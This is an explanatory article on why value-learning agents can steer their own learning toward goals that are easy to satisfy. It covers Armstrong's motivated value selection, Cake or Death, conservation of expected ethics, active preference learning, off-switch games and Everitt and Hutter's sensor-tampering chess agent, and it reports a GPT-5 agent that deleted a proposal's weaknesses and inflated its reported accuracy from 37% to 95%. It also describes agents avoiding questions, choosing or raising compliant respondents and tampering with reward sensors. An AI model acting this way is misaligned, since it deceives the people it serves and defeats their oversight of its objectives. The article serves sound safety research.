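# Why value-learning agents can favour goals that are easy to satisfy

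## What is a value learner, and when is a goal cheap to satisfy?

A value learner is an agent that is uncertain about its objective, infers it from evidence such as what people do, say or rate highly, and acts on what it infers. Designers use this approach because people struggle to write down everything they want from a machine, and usually find it easier to demonstrate what they want or judge the results. If the agent acts while it is still learning, its actions may affect what it learns. Some objectives are much easier to score well on than others, so the agent may raise its expected score by steering its learning toward an easy one.

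Suppose a software assistant has one afternoon to work on its owner's old photographs. The owner wants one of two jobs done, and the assistant considers them equally likely. One is sorting the pictures by date, which the assistant can finish for a score of 10. The other is writing captions that name the people in each picture, but there is time for only part of the collection, so the best possible score is 4. Doing the wrong job scores 0. The assistant can ask the owner which job it is, and the owner will answer truthfully. It can also search last month's messages, which have no bearing on today's job and which it already knows mention only sorting.

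Suppose the assistant's learning rule treats either source as final, and the assistant scores itself by whichever objective it ends up with. Asking the owner leads to a 10 half the time and a 4 the other half, an average of 7. Searching the messages leads to a certain 10, so the assistant does that and sorts the photographs. The owner is still as likely as before to want captions, so the work is worth 5 to them on average. Compared with asking, the assistant's own estimate is 3 points higher, but the owner gets 2 points less. This happens because the learning rule treats text the assistant already knew as new information.

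### Objectives as hypotheses

In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The agent looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected return. The return is usually a sum of rewards over time in which later rewards count for less (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A utility function similarly assigns a number to each whole outcome. The difference matters little here, and Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, remove it by defining a reward function over complete histories, meaning full records of an agent's actions and observations.

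Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, list two conditions under which such a function can represent someone's preferences: the person can compare any two options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The function then gives the higher number to whichever option the person prefers.

For a value learner, each candidate function is a hypothesis about what the person wants. The agent starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to sum to one. If owners who want captions ask "who is this?" on 60% of days, and owners who want sorting do so on 20%, one such question raises the probability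 that the owner wants captions from 1/2 to 3/4. A learning process is any rule that turns a history into probabilities over hypotheses, including rules that don't follow Bayes, such as the photo assistant's.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as observing human behaviour and inferring the reward function that would make it optimal. The data rarely determine the reward function because, as Yu and colleagues point out, several different ones may explain the same behaviour. For example, someone who spends an hour working out when photographs were taken may want them in chronological order, or may be looking for the ones from a particular birthday party.

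Preference learning works from comparisons instead. A person sees two answers and picks one, and the standard model makes the probability of each choice depend on the difference in reward:

$$P(a \succ a') = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(a')}}$$

A one-point lead gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities. Zeng and colleagues note that in general no unique reward function fits the comparisons best, although fixing the reward of one reference answer can make the best fit unique. A reward model is a neural network that engineers train to predict such judgements and then use to supply the reward for training another model.

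Most current practice separates learning from acting. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the template for language models: collect preference data, fit a reward model, then optimise a policy against it. If developers follow that order strictly, the policy that would benefit from an easily satisfied reward model does not yet exist when people give their ratings, so it cannot influence them. Armstrong and colleagues study an agent that has a single life and must learn its reward function while maximising it. Such an agent can optimise the human feedback it learns from.

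An assistance game also combines the two. The person and the machine share one objective, but only the person knows it, and the machine learns about it from what the person does. The modeller's assumptions about where preferences come from matter a good deal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person's preferences may change from round to round, but their sequence is fixed before play begins, so the machine can't change what the person wants, though its actions may still affect how much it learns.

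### Attainable value

Whether a value learner has anything to gain from steering depends on how well it could do under each hypothesis. The attainable value of a hypothesis $R$ is the most the agent could expect to score, in its actual circumstances, if $R$ were true:

$$V^*(R) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,R(h) \mid \pi\,]$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the agent's policies and $h$ is the history that results. This is the ordinary problem of finding an optimal policy, which Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, state as maximising expected utility under the agent's beliefs about its environment. The value learner can work through that problem once per hypothesis. A hypothesis is cheap to satisfy if its attainable value is high for little effort, compared with its rivals on the same scale.

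Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. In their grid-world version, the agent starts one step from a pile of money and one step from a stethoscope. The banker's reward function gives 10 for the money, the doctor's gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every step. The agent can therefore get 9.9 under the banker's reward function but only 0.9 under the doctor's, so the banker's is much easier to satisfy.

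How easy a goal is to satisfy depends on the agent and its situation as much as on the goal. With good face-recognition software, the photo assistant could caption the whole collection by four o'clock, and captioning would be no harder than sorting. How easy a goal is to satisfy also doesn't depend on how likely it is to be the right one. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chess-playing agent with two candidate utility functions and only two reachable outcomes, a neutral position and a loss. The function that penalises losing has probability 2/3 and an attainable value of 0, while the one that rewards losing has probability 1/3 and an attainable value of 1. Comparing attainable values requires a common scale, because multiplying a reward function by ten multiplies its attainable value by ten without changing any preferences.

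Attainable value becomes a temptation through the way a value learner scores its plans. In the account that Armstrong and colleagues give, the value of a policy is the expected reward according to the function the agent will have learned by the end:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

The policy affects which history $h$ occurs. The history determines both how well the agent did according to each hypothesis $R$, which is $R(h)$, and how much weight that hypothesis receives, which is $P(R \mid h)$. An agent with a known objective can improve its score only by increasing $R(h)$.

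A value learner needs to judge its plans by the goal it will have after learning, because otherwise it may see no reason to learn. A forum post, *Value learners & wireheading*, illustrates this with a drone that must deliver a sandwich but does not know whether the customer is at home or at work. The drone can find out with a little effort. If it judged that step by its present goal, an even mixture of the two possibilities, both destinations would look equally good whatever it discovered, and the effort would seem wasted. But an agent that judges its plans by its future goal also has a reason to care which goal that will be.

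In the photograph example, if the assistant will settle on sorting with probability $p$ and on captions otherwise, and then do the job it has settled on, its expected score is $10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p$. Raising the probability of sorting by ten percentage points therefore adds 0.6. In general, the gain is the shift in probability times the difference between the two attainable values, so it is zero if the goals are equally easy or if the agent can't predictably shift the probability. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when the agent can influence it in this way.

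### How the bias gets in

An agent can steer its learning by asking only the questions it expects to favour the hypothesis whose goal is easy to satisfy. It can also shape the evidence, for example by asking leading questions, bribing a respondent or feeding itself the answers. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists all three as options for a sufficiently advanced agent. When an instruction is loose, the agent can also choose the interpretation it is best able to satisfy.

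The last of these needs no conversation, and language models have many chances to do it. Saparina and Lapata (2025) observe in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that models often commit silently to one reading of an ambiguous request, although a silent choice need not be self-serving. *Just Do It!?* (2025) contains a more suggestive case. An agent running on GPT-5, told to ensure that a proposal was accepted, deleted the section on weaknesses and changed a reported accuracy from 37% to 95%. It could have polished the grammar and style instead with hardly any more work, but the fabrication offered a better chance of acceptance, and so a higher attainable value under the reading "accepted by any means". This is one example, not a controlled test, and a model that gave too little weight to honesty might have done the same.

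### What the bias is not

The bias is easily confused with reward hacking, a much more familiar fault in which an agent exploits a fixed but badly written objective by finding behaviour that scores well but that nobody intended. Everitt and Hutter give an extreme example, in which a chess agent that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss modifies its sensors to report 1 permanently. The agent's goal of maximising the reported number stays the same throughout, whereas in a biased value learner the goal changes. A designer can respond to reward hacking by writing a better scoring rule, but a value learner may steer away from the true objective even when its hypotheses include a flawless description of it.

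The distinction between value learners and reward maximisers is not perfectly sharp. Everitt and Hutter also consider a value learner that treats its reward signal as evidence about the true utility function, with no limits on what it may do to the signal. They prove that this agent assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser does. It therefore tampers with the same sensor for the same payoff, although it is described as seeking evidence for a utility function that its situation already satisfies rather than as seeking reward.

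A preference for easy work can also be harmless. If the photo assistant cannot find out which job its owner wants, it should sort, because sorting has an expected score of 5 and captioning an expected score of 2. Armstrong describes a similar case, in which an agent considers two goals equally likely and will learn which one is easy before it has to act. The agent will pursue the easy one, and Armstrong sees no problem with that, since the agent's probabilities still reflect the evidence and it is doing the best it can under uncertainty.

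A well-behaved assistant and a biased one treat information differently. A truthful answer from the owner raises the expected score from 5 to 7, so a well-behaved assistant asks whenever the penalty for asking is less than 2 points, and sorts without asking when the penalty is higher. A biased one turns down the answer even when there is no penalty, or accepts a penalty to get a reply it can already predict. Watching an assistant sort photographs therefore reveals very little about whether it is biased, unless the observer also knows which questions it could have asked and the penalty for each.

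### Origins

The idea of a value learner goes back to *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011), which proposed an agent that weighs many possible utility functions by their probability, given its history of interaction, instead of maximising a fixed reward. An early forum article on "value loading", with its content credited to Dewey, warns that the scheme is open to manipulation if the agent's actions can change the probability it expects to assign to a utility function later. By October 2012 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had posted *Cake, or death!*, a thought experiment in which an agent avoids a question because the answer would commit it to the harder task. After a further post in 2014, Armstrong named the problem "motivated value selection" in the 2015 paper and set out conditions for avoiding it. The following year, Everitt and Hutter extended the concern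 to inverse reinforcement learning, arguing that any value learner that relies on a signal it can tamper with may learn an easier utility function. The fullest formal treatment came in 2020, when Armstrong and colleagues defined the properties a learning process needs so that an agent gains nothing by manipulating it.

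## Why would a learner avoid some questions and seek out others?

An agent with fixed values never has a reason to turn down free information. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, in answer to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised a decade earlier. Someone betting on a horse can calculate its chance of winning from the jockey's name alone, or from everything they know about the race. Each figure is correct for the evidence behind it, and the puzzle is why the bettor should prefer the one that uses more evidence. Good answered that the bettor can expect to choose better by using more evidence. Torsell, in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

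A biased value learner does turn down free information, so one of the assumptions in Good's proof must fail for it.

### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can either choose an act $a$ now or first learn, at no cost, which of several possible answers $e$ to a question is true. If its utility function is $U$, then

$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e]\ \le\ \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid e]$$

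The left side is the average value when the agent picks one act before hearing the answer, and the right side is the average when it hears the answer first and then picks the best act for it. For any given answer, the act picked in advance does no better than the best act for that answer, so the left side can't exceed the right. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best for every answer, in which case the answer makes no difference to what the agent does. For the photo assistant, the best single act is sorting, worth 5, while hearing the owner's answer first is worth 7.

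In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the proof's assumptions. Finding out the answer must not change the thing being investigated, as it does when Costello, in an Abbott and Costello film, checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz adds that the true answer must make no difference to the value of an act in a given state of the world. Even then, knowing the answer can change that value. A crime novel is equally enjoyable whoever the murderer is, but less enjoyable for a reader who has looked up the name.

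The proof can still hold when the agent is uncertain about its objective. The agent can treat "the owner wants captions" as one more unknown fact about the world, so captioning has one fixed value if the fact is true and another if it is false. The proof no longer applies when the agent values the same act differently depending on whether it has heard the answer, as the reader does with the novel.

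### Cake or Death

*Cake, or death!* describes a thought experiment in which an agent considers two utility functions equally likely. One gives 1 for each cake the agent bakes, and the other gives 1 for each death it causes. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, so the death goal is easier to satisfy. Before acting, it may ask its programmer which utility function is correct, and it will accept the answer completely.

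In what Armstrong calls the naive version of the problem, a badly specified agent refuses to ask the programmer which goal to pursue. Its present values weight cake and death equally, so each cake or death is worth 0.5. If the programmer says "cake", the agent will bake one cake, worth 0.5. If the programmer says "death", it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking therefore scores 1 on average, while causing three deaths without asking scores 1.5. Like the sandwich drone that saw no point in learning the address, the agent judges its later actions by its present values. It would refuse to ask regardless of which goal was easier. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, asking would still score 1 and not asking would still score 1.5.

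The corrected rule scores each outcome by the values the agent will have when it reaches that outcome. One cake is worth 1 to an agent that has heard "cake", and three deaths are worth 3 to an agent that has heard "death". Asking now has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, compared with 1.5 for not asking, so the agent asks, as we would expect from Good's theorem.

The bias towards easy goals appears once the agent can predict the programmer's answer. Suppose it has worked out from earlier observations that the programmer will say "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values remain an even mixture, because its learning rule responds only to hearing the answer, not to predicting it. It would then cause three deaths, worth 1.5 under that mixture, so it prefers not to ask. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability.

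The agent can avoid the question even when it is unsure of the answer. If it expects "cake" with probability $q$, asking is worth $q + 3(1-q) = 3 - 2q$, while keeping quiet is worth 1.5 whatever $q$ is, so the agent avoids the question once $q$ exceeds 3/4. An agent that counted its own prediction as evidence would value silence at the larger of $q$ and $3(1-q)$, which is never more than the value of asking. At $q = 0.9$, silence would be worth 0.9 and asking 1.2.

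The same fault can make an agent too eager to ask. Suppose it can make three cakes or cause one death, and again expects the programmer to say "cake". If it doesn't ask, it makes three cakes and scores them at 1.5. If it asks, it makes the same three cakes but scores them at 3. The answer doesn't change what the agent does, so by Good's reasoning it is worth nothing, but the agent would give up anything worth less than 1.5 to hear it. Armstrong warns that this could include things that matter a great deal to people.

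### Conservation of expected ethics

A Bayesian can't expect its belief in an ordinary fact to rise or fall on average. In the earlier example, the owner's question "who is this?" raised the probability of captions from 1/2 to 3/4. The assistant expects to hear that question with probability 0.4, and not hearing it lowers the probability of captions to 1/3. The average is 0.4 × 3/4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as the starting probability. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which gives the rule its name, concludes that a true Bayesian can seek evidence to test a theory but not to confirm it.

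Armstrong requires the same of beliefs about values. Let $C(u)$ be the claim that $u$ is the correct utility function. Then for every $u$ and every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}[P(C(u)) \mid a] = P(C(u))$$

Armstrong calls this condition conservation of expected ethics. It allows large changes in the agent's probabilities, as when an unpredictable answer from the programmer moves the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to either 0 or 1 and the average stays at 0.5. But if the agent knows that the programmer will say "cake", it knows the probability will be 1 after asking, so the condition requires it to be 1 already. The agent then gains nothing by not asking, because it values three deaths at 0 and will bake the cake either way.

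A Bayesian agent does not get this property automatically. It may handle all its evidence about the world correctly, but its designers wrote the rule that links the state of the world to the correct utility function. In Armstrong's set-up, a "world" contains only what actually happens, so an agent that never asks isn't in a world where the programmer says "cake". A commenter on *Cake, or death!* observed that the problem seems to go away if a world also specifies what would happen under each of the agent's possible strategies. The programmer's answer is then a fact about the world even if nobody asks for it, and the agent can learn that fact by predicting the answer.

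The condition also rules out excessive eagerness to learn. An agent that meets it seeks to learn its values only to make better decisions, and would have no reason to learn them if it couldn't affect the world. Designers may want a more curious agent, at least early in its training, but Armstrong cautions that an extra preference for learning its values would give the agent new reasons to avoid people. It might avoid someone likely to contradict what others had told it, because the conversation would leave it less sure of its values.

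### When a statement mixes facts and values

Conservation of expected ethics does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the agent knows that it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and that it will learn which is which before it has to act. With its values split evenly between the two, it plans to make whichever is easier and expects to score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

Suppose a reliable adviser is going to say that the moral option is the hard one. If the agent hears this, it will find out which option is hard, make one of it, and score 1, so it would rather not hear the adviser. If it expected to hear that the moral option is the easy one, it would anticipate a score of 3 and strongly prefer to ask.

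The condition doesn't prevent either reaction. Because the situation is symmetrical between cake and death, the probability that cake is moral is 1/2 before the conversation and averages 1/2 after it. But the conversation changes how the values are connected to the facts. The adviser's remark takes the probability that cake is moral to 0 if cake is easy, and to 1 if cake is hard.

Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact $h$:

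$$\mathbb{E}[P(C(u)) \mid h, a] = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

An agent that can foresee the adviser's remark must believe, before hearing it, that the easy option is wrong, whether that is death or cake. It expects to make the hard option and score 1 either way, so it loses nothing by listening. If it can't predict which of the two remarks it will hear, listening is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it chooses to listen.

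The stronger condition is hard to implement because it covers every fact that might bear on what is right. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that satisfies it, and suspected that the condition might have to cover fewer facts to be useful. The 2015 paper instead describes a design that makes the agent indifferent to changes in its values.

### Choosing whom to ask

An agent that must ask somebody can still choose whom to ask. In a variation on Cake or Death, a hundred people would answer "cake" and one would answer "death", and the agent knows who would give which answer. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, as before. Asking a person at random is worth about 1.02, less than the 1.5 it gets for not asking, but asking the one person who would say "death" is worth 3.

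Each of these people may answer honestly. The fault is in the learning rule, which treats a reply that the agent could already predict as new information, just as it did when the photo assistant searched old messages.

A designer might require the agent to pick its respondent at random, but this works only if the agent can't change the population. Suppose the agent also raises the next generation of a thousand people and can decide how they will answer. If it raises them all to say "death", a randomly chosen person will give that answer about 91% of the time, and the value of asking rises to about 2.8.

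Armstrong also describes less drastic methods. An agent could put certain questions to people when they are tired, or use a word that it understands differently from the person answering. It could also exploit people's tendency to judge similar cases differently. Many will accept pulling a lever to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of several, but object to pushing someone in front of the train to save the others. An agent that generalises from examples could ask about whichever case supports the conclusion it prefers.

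### How current systems choose their questions

In active preference learning, a system chooses which comparisons to ask people to make, usually because human answers are expensive. Whether such a system can inherit the bias depends on how it scores possible questions and how it updates after getting an answer.

The standard score is the expected gain in information. If $w$ stands for the unknown parameters of the reward function and $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the system picks the question $q$ with the largest value of

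$$I(q; w) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}[H(w \mid \text{answer to } q)]$$

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes this as the state of the art, but argues that reducing uncertainty about the parameters isn't always the right aim. Robots in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) use it to choose pairs of movements for a person to compare. Other methods look for uncertainty differently. For example, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours nearly tied pairs of responses, treating these as the most ambiguous.

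None of these scores depends on how well the agent could do under each hypothesis. In Cake or Death, a reliable answer carries one bit of information if the agent can't predict it and none if the agent can, regardless of which goal the answer supports or whether the agent could cause three deaths or three hundred. Choosing questions for their information therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the easy goal. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) favours "easy" questions, but "easy" there means that a person can answer with confidence, not that the goal is easy for the robot.

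An agent that chooses questions purely for information gain can waste them on matters that don't affect what it should do. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can take only four steps. Both of its plausible routes pick up the cherry and neither picks up the pear, so it needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. Under the paper's method, the agent looks for the two plausible policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then asks the question that reveals most about that difference.

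They tested the method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, they measured the regret, meaning the return lost compared with the best policy. For a swimming robot, regret was 2.4 with their method and 13.3 when questions were chosen by information gain about the reward function. For an ant-like robot, the figures were 2.2 and 17.2. The method did not necessarily produce a more accurate reward function overall.

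This method does take account of what the agent can achieve, but it chooses questions based on uncertainty about the difference between two policies, regardless of which one the answer will favour, so it shouldn't inherit the bias. The experiments can't confirm this, because a fixed reward function generated all the answers and no choice of question could have changed it. The method also learns little about outcomes the agent can't currently reach, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting reward model might not generalise well to other environments.

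A system can also choose questions by the reward it expects to gain from the answers. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, use the expected value of information, which is the difference between the two sides of Good's inequality. Their robot estimates how much the answer to each of several possible questions would improve its next action, and asks the best question if the improvement exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulation it scored better than robots that asked at random or whenever they were uncertain, and it needed fewer questions.

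This approach can have the same bias if the learning rule breaks conservation of expected ethics. When the agent can make three cakes and foresees the answer "cake", the calculation gives the question a value of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, although the answer won't change what the agent does. When it can make one cake or cause three deaths, the same question has a value of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent wouldn't ask it under any positive threshold. If the agent updates correctly on an accurate model of the person, Good's theorem applies and no question has a negative value. The robot in Myers and colleagues' study relies on the standard model of how people choose between two options. If real people depart from that model in ways the robot can predict but its learning rule doesn't account for, the robot could exploit those differences.

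Even a correct calculation treats easy and hard goals differently. If the agent that can make one cake or cause three deaths is 80% sure of "death", acting at once is worth 2.4 and asking is worth 2.6, a gain of 0.2. If it is 80% sure of "cake", acting at once is worth 0.8 and asking is worth 1.4, a gain of 0.6. If it asks only when the gain is above 0.3, it would double-check an apparent instruction to make cake, the hard goal, but carry out an apparent instruction to cause deaths, the easy one, without asking. This is reasonable if the two scores are truly comparable, because wrongly giving up the easy goal loses 3 and wrongly giving up the hard one loses only 1. The agent isn't steering its beliefs, although an observer could easily think it was.

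Some recent methods favour high-scoring candidates without calculating the value of the answer. *UBP2* (2026) combines predicted preference with uncertainty, so that the system asks about behaviour that might turn out to be very good. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) has a setting that shifts the questions between comparisons among strong candidates and the most uncertain comparisons. The person can still reject the candidates these methods favour, so the likelier problem is that behaviour the model underrates may rarely come up for comparison, leaving the mistake uncorrected.

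*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistical aspects of the field, describes methods that choose both which comparison to show and which annotator to ask, based on how much the answer should improve the reward model. If a designer replaced that measure with expected reward, and the reward model did not account for how the system had picked its annotators, the system would have the same reason to seek out agreeable people as the agent that finds the one person who would say "death".

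### Refusing to ask for other reasons

An agent may also decline to learn for reasons unrelated to how easy a goal is to satisfy. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can carry out a plan, do nothing, or propose the plan and let a person approve or reject it. The robot wants what the person wants but is unsure what that is. If the person chooses rationally, the robot never does worse by deferring. The paper calls this reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem on the value of information.

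Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that this result relies on assumptions that real systems may not meet. Good's theorem requires an agent that maximises expected utility, but designers might prefer one that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or one that uses ranges of probability when it has too little evidence for exact figures. Both kinds of agent sometimes reject free information, the first kind because the information might mislead it. The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a well-informed agent should have some doubt that it will, and any such doubt creates situations in which it should refuse to learn.

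Neth's other objection applies even to an agent that meets all of Good's assumptions. An assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking Alice, and booking only if she approves, has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is always right. But if there is a chance $\epsilon$ that she gives the wrong answer, the expected value of asking is $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, so Rob does better to book without asking once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%.

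This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because when Rob defers to Alice he also gives up the option of ignoring her answer. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would still expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 to her after she refused, so he would book the hotel anyway if he were free to choose. He therefore has no reason to avoid hearing her answer, even though he has no reason to obey it.

Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably overrule Alice when she has probably made a mistake, if his initial beliefs are reasonable. But designers made Rob uncertain so that they would not have to specify Alice's preferences correctly, and now they have to specify his initial beliefs about those preferences correctly instead. Giving people better information may not help, because it can make an assistant defer less often. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example of this, although it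 also proves that making either side better informed never lowers their expected payoff.

Neth also mentions, and sets aside, the possibility that Rob's proposal changes what Alice wants. Good's theorem assumes that asking a question has no such effect. If asking does change Alice's preferences, Rob may have an incentive to ask in a way that makes them easier to satisfy.

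## How can a learner bend the evidence in inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning usually works from a finished record. Someone drives a car or tidies a room, an engineer records what they do, and an algorithm that can't change the recording then looks for a reward function that would explain it. The algorithm may still settle on a reward function that is very easy to satisfy, but only because the record doesn't rule that function out. An agent that acts while it watches the person can also change what goes into the record.

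### What behaviour leaves undecided

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and found that the set is large. It always includes a reward of zero everywhere because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal for that function. The same is true of any other constant reward. Ng and Russell proposed a rule of thumb, which was to choose a function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This avoids constant rewards because they give no margin.

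Many newer methods assume that people choose noisily but take better actions more often. A constant reward then predicts that a person will take every action equally often, so consistent behaviour counts against it. Even so, the data don't single out one function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out what remains undecided. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward $r$ with

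$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next state. Both functions lead to the same behaviour, so no amount of data from that environment can separate them. When the agent adds up its discounted rewards over an unlimited future, the extra terms cancel except for $\Phi$ of the starting state. Two reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well can therefore differ in attainable value by any amount.

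Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that demonstrations by the same person under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve much of the ambiguity. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), the ambiguity is harmless in applications where every reward function that fits the demonstrations works as well as the true one, but it has caused problems when researchers transferred a learned reward function to a new environment.

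Observing a person in more environments doesn't help if the person makes mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all their biases. An observer who knows exactly what someone would do in every situation still has to split that behaviour into a reward function and a planner. Any reward function fits, because there is always some planner that produces the behaviour from it, even if that planner ignores the reward function.

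When many explanations fit, the usual response is to prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that this doesn't help. One of the simplest explanations is that the person has a reward of zero everywhere and just happens to act as they do. The observer can also take any sensible explanation, reverse the reward function, and suppose that the person is trying to minimise it, which gives the same behaviour with a program that is hardly any longer. Similarly, if the observer sees someone lose at chess, that person may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose.

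Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation can't supply. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods. Most of us would call this a bias, but the payments alone don't rule out a preference. Since people often agree about when others are being irrational, Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people already share normative assumptions.

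### When a constant hypothesis matters

A constant hypothesis doesn't by itself change what a value learner does. Suppose the photo assistant gives a 20% probability to the hypothesis that its owner is easygoing and would value any outcome at 10, even if the assistant did nothing. It splits the other 80% equally between the owner wanting sorting and the owner wanting captions, which are worth 10 and 4 as before. Sorting now has an expected score of 6, captioning 3.6 and doing nothing 2. The easygoing hypothesis adds 2 points to every option, so it doesn't change which is best.

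The hypothesis that the owner is easygoing does matter if the assistant can raise its probability. If the assistant could make itself certain of that hypothesis, it would expect a score of 10 for doing nothing. The hypothesis can be unlikely at the start, as long as it has a high attainable value and the assistant can produce evidence for it. The assistant would have no such incentive if the constant reward were zero, because it can score more than zero under either of the other hypotheses. It would have one if those hypotheses offered only losses.

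In passive IRL, the agent's actions can't produce this evidence. A constant hypothesis may hinder an engineer who wants to know what a person values, but the agent can't gain by making the hypothesis look true.

### A learner that controls its own evidence

Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper models an agent that can interfere with its evidence. The agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. The state includes both the outside world and the agent's sensors. A person, whom they call the principal, looks at the state and gives it an inner reward

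$$\check r = u^*(s)$$

where $u^*$ is the true utility function. The agent never sees this number directly. It sees the observed reward

$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

where the delusion function $d_s$ describes what the sensors do to the inner reward. If the agent leaves its sensors alone, $d_s$ returns the number unchanged. If it fixes them to report 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the principal thinks.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ is about what will happen, where $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that an action leads to a state and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of observing a reward there. $C$ is about what the principal wants, and starts with a prior $C(u)$ for each candidate utility function. Given a utility function, the agent treats a reward as possible only if it equals the utility of the state, so $C(r\mid s,u)$ is 1 if $u(s)=r$ and 0 otherwise. After observing a reward, the agent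 rules out the functions that assign the state a different utility and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion to get $C(u\mid s,r)$. Before the observation, the probability of a reward under $C$ is $C(r\mid s)$, the total prior probability of the functions that assign the state that utility.

The weakness is that $C$ treats the observed reward as if it were the inner reward. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, $B$ correctly predicts a reading of 1, but $C$ still treats that reading as the principal's verdict. Like Armstrong and colleagues, Everitt and Hutter score an action by the utility function the agent will believe in afterwards:

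$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s\mid a) \sum_r B(r\mid s) \sum_u u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

Their example is the chess agent that can reach only a neutral position or a loss. Both of its utility functions give the neutral position 0. The true one, $u_1$ (probability 2/3), gives a loss −1, and the other, $u_2$ (probability 1/3), gives it 1. The agent can control both the position and the sensor. Three of its options are:

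| Position and sensor | Reward observed | Belief afterwards | Value to the agent | Value by its starting beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, sensor intact | 0 | $u_1$ 2/3, $u_2$ 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, sensor intact | −1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 | $u_1$ after −1, $u_2$ after 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Loss, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | $u_2$ | 1 | −1/3 |

When the agent loses and observes a reward of 1, it rules out $u_1$, which gives a loss −1. The probability of $u_2$ becomes

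$$C(u_2\mid \text{loss},1) = \frac{\tfrac13\cdot 1}{\tfrac23\cdot 0+\tfrac13\cdot 1} = 1$$

The agent then values the loss at 1 and honest play in the neutral position at 0, so it prefers to lose and tamper with the sensor. It has made the less likely utility function look true because that function is easier to satisfy. The principal, who wanted the agent not to lose, gets −1.

The proof that such an agent is equivalent to an ordinary reward maximiser takes one line. Once it has observed $r$, the only utility functions left are those with $u(s)=r$, so

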